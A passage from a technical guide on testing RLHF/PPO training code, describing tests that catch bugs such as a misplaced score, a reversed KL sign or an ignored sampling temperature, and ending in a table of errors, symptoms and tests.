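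This test doesn't detect code that always reads the score one token too early. To catch that error, the program should print the token at which it reads the score. The examples should include a short answer, one that ends exactly at the length limit, one cut off by the limit, and one with a left-padded prompt.

Before the first update, the probability ratios should all be 1. Dropout, inconsistent position numbers or a one-token shift in only one of the two probability calculations will change them. If both calculations contain the same mistake, the ratios are still 1, so this test can miss an omitted sampling temperature unless one set of probabilities comes from the sampler.

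Counting sampled tokens can reveal that error. Suppose the code gives the first token of an answer a probability of 80%. In 10,000 samples from the same prompt, that token should come first in about 79% to 81% of them. If the sampler uses a temperature of 0.7 and the code ignores it, the share will be 88%. The same test also reveals top-k sampling, as well as a minimum length if EOS is among the likely tokens.

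Checking that the KL is near zero before training, as described earlier, catches a wrong reference checkpoint, but not shared weights or a reversed KL sign. Adding a little random noise to the policy's weights and sampling new answers can reveal both. The average KL should now be positive. If it is still zero, the policy and reference model share weights. The average total reward should also be lower than the average score. If it is higher, the KL penalty has the wrong sign.

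### Toy rewards with a known optimum

The formula for the optimal policy makes it possible to test a whole training run. Replace the reward model with a function that gives one particular token a score of 1 and all others 0, and limit answers to one token. Suppose the reference model gives the rewarded token a probability of 10%, and β = 0.5. Different errors then lead to different final probabilities:

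| Code | Final probability of the rewarded token |
|---|---|
| Correct | 45% |
| Score never reaches the loss | 10% |
| Reward sign reversed | 1.5% |
| Scores doubled, or β halved | 86% |
| k3 in the loss | 59% |
| KL penalty missing, or its sign reversed | 100% |

β is deliberately large because at β = 0.05 the correct answer would be almost 100%, so even a run without any KL penalty would look right.

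One-token answers can't reveal errors that depend on length. A second test uses a toy reward that gives every answer the same score, say 2, and a length limit that answers rarely reach. A constant score doesn't change the optimal policy, so the average length should stay the same. Answers would get shorter with γ = 0.99 or reward whitening, and longer if the score were written at the end of the padding. Turning off advantage whitening helps, because whitening would amplify the small random advantages that remain.

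### Comparing gradients

A more direct test compares the code's gradient with an exact one. With a vocabulary of four tokens and answers of up to three tokens, there are at most 64 possible answers. A short program can list them all, write the average of R as a function of the policy's weights and differentiate it. The gradient of the PPO loss, averaged over the same answers and weighted by their probabilities, should point in the opposite direction, since optimizers minimize the loss. The comparison should use the first update, where clipping has no effect, and λ = 1, so that errors in the value model cancel.

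Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a bug that calls for this kind of test. TRL's GRPO code can multiply each token's KL estimate by its policy ratio, the correction used in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Under one setting, the code used a single average ratio for the whole answer. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with DeepSeek's formula. Bajaj writes that the training curves of affected runs looked normal, but shows no such runs. (The paper also prints the ratio with the reference model in the denominator, where the correction uses the policy that wrote the answer.)

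The weather example shows why the loss wouldn't reveal this bug at the first update. All ratios are 1, so both versions give the same loss, but the KL term puts different weights on the tokens' gradients:

| | Sunny | and | warm | EOS | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token's own ratio | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| One average ratio | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.40 |

Even the sums agree, so the test has to compare individual weights. The exact gradient should be computed from the formula, not with existing code, because that code may contain the same mistake, and the test would then pass.

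Another gradient test is to split one batch into micro-batches in several ways and check that the optimizer receives the same gradient each time. This test would have caught both bugs that Limozin and colleagues found.

### Reading samples during training

Reading samples can reveal errors that nobody thought to write an automatic test for, and it takes little time if the program regularly prints a few answers with their scores. A glance at the samples would have exposed OpenAI's 2019 sign error or the summaries without spaces. Someone also has to be available to stop the run, or the program has to stop it when measures such as the KL, the average length or the share of finished answers go outside set limits.

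People can't detect small errors by reading a few samples. They can't tell a probability of 59% from one of 45%, or see that the KL penalty is 30% too weak. Small evaluations have the same weakness. *What Broke & Why* mentions one whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500.

### Errors, symptoms and tests

| Error | Visible symptom | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Score read at the wrong token | Score may still improve; answers end oddly | Print the token at which the code reads the score |
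| Score written into a masked slot | Flat score, KL near zero | One-token toy reward |
| Score placed before EOS | None in the reward total | Exact gradient |
| EOS treated as padding in fine-tuning | Answers run to the length limit | Print the loss mask for one example |
| Wrong positions or attention mask | An answer's KL depends on its batch | Compare results with and without padding |
| Dropout left on | KL often negative from the start | Ratios at the first update |
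| Reward sign reversed | Fluent but bad text, normal KL | One-token toy reward; reading samples |
| KL sign reversed | Rising KL, often gibberish | Add noise to the policy and check the total reward |
| Sampling temperature ignored | KL rises faster than expected | Compare token counts with probabilities |
| Top-k or minimum length | Negative KL | Compare token counts with probabilities |
| Wrong reference checkpoint | Positive KL before training | KL before the first update |
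| Reference model shares the policy's weights | KL exactly zero throughout | Add noise to the policy and check the KL |
| k3 in the loss | Often none | One-token toy reward; exact gradient |
| γ below 1, or a constant added by reward whitening | Answers grow or shrink | Same score for every answer |
| Loss averaged within each answer | Wrong answers may grow longer | Exact gradient |
| Loss averaged within each micro-batch | Results depend on micro-batch size | Split one batch in several ways |
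| Different Adam formula | Frequent clipping and KL spikes early on | Replay of recorded data |
| Reward function receives text it shouldn't | Often none | Change that text and compare the scores |
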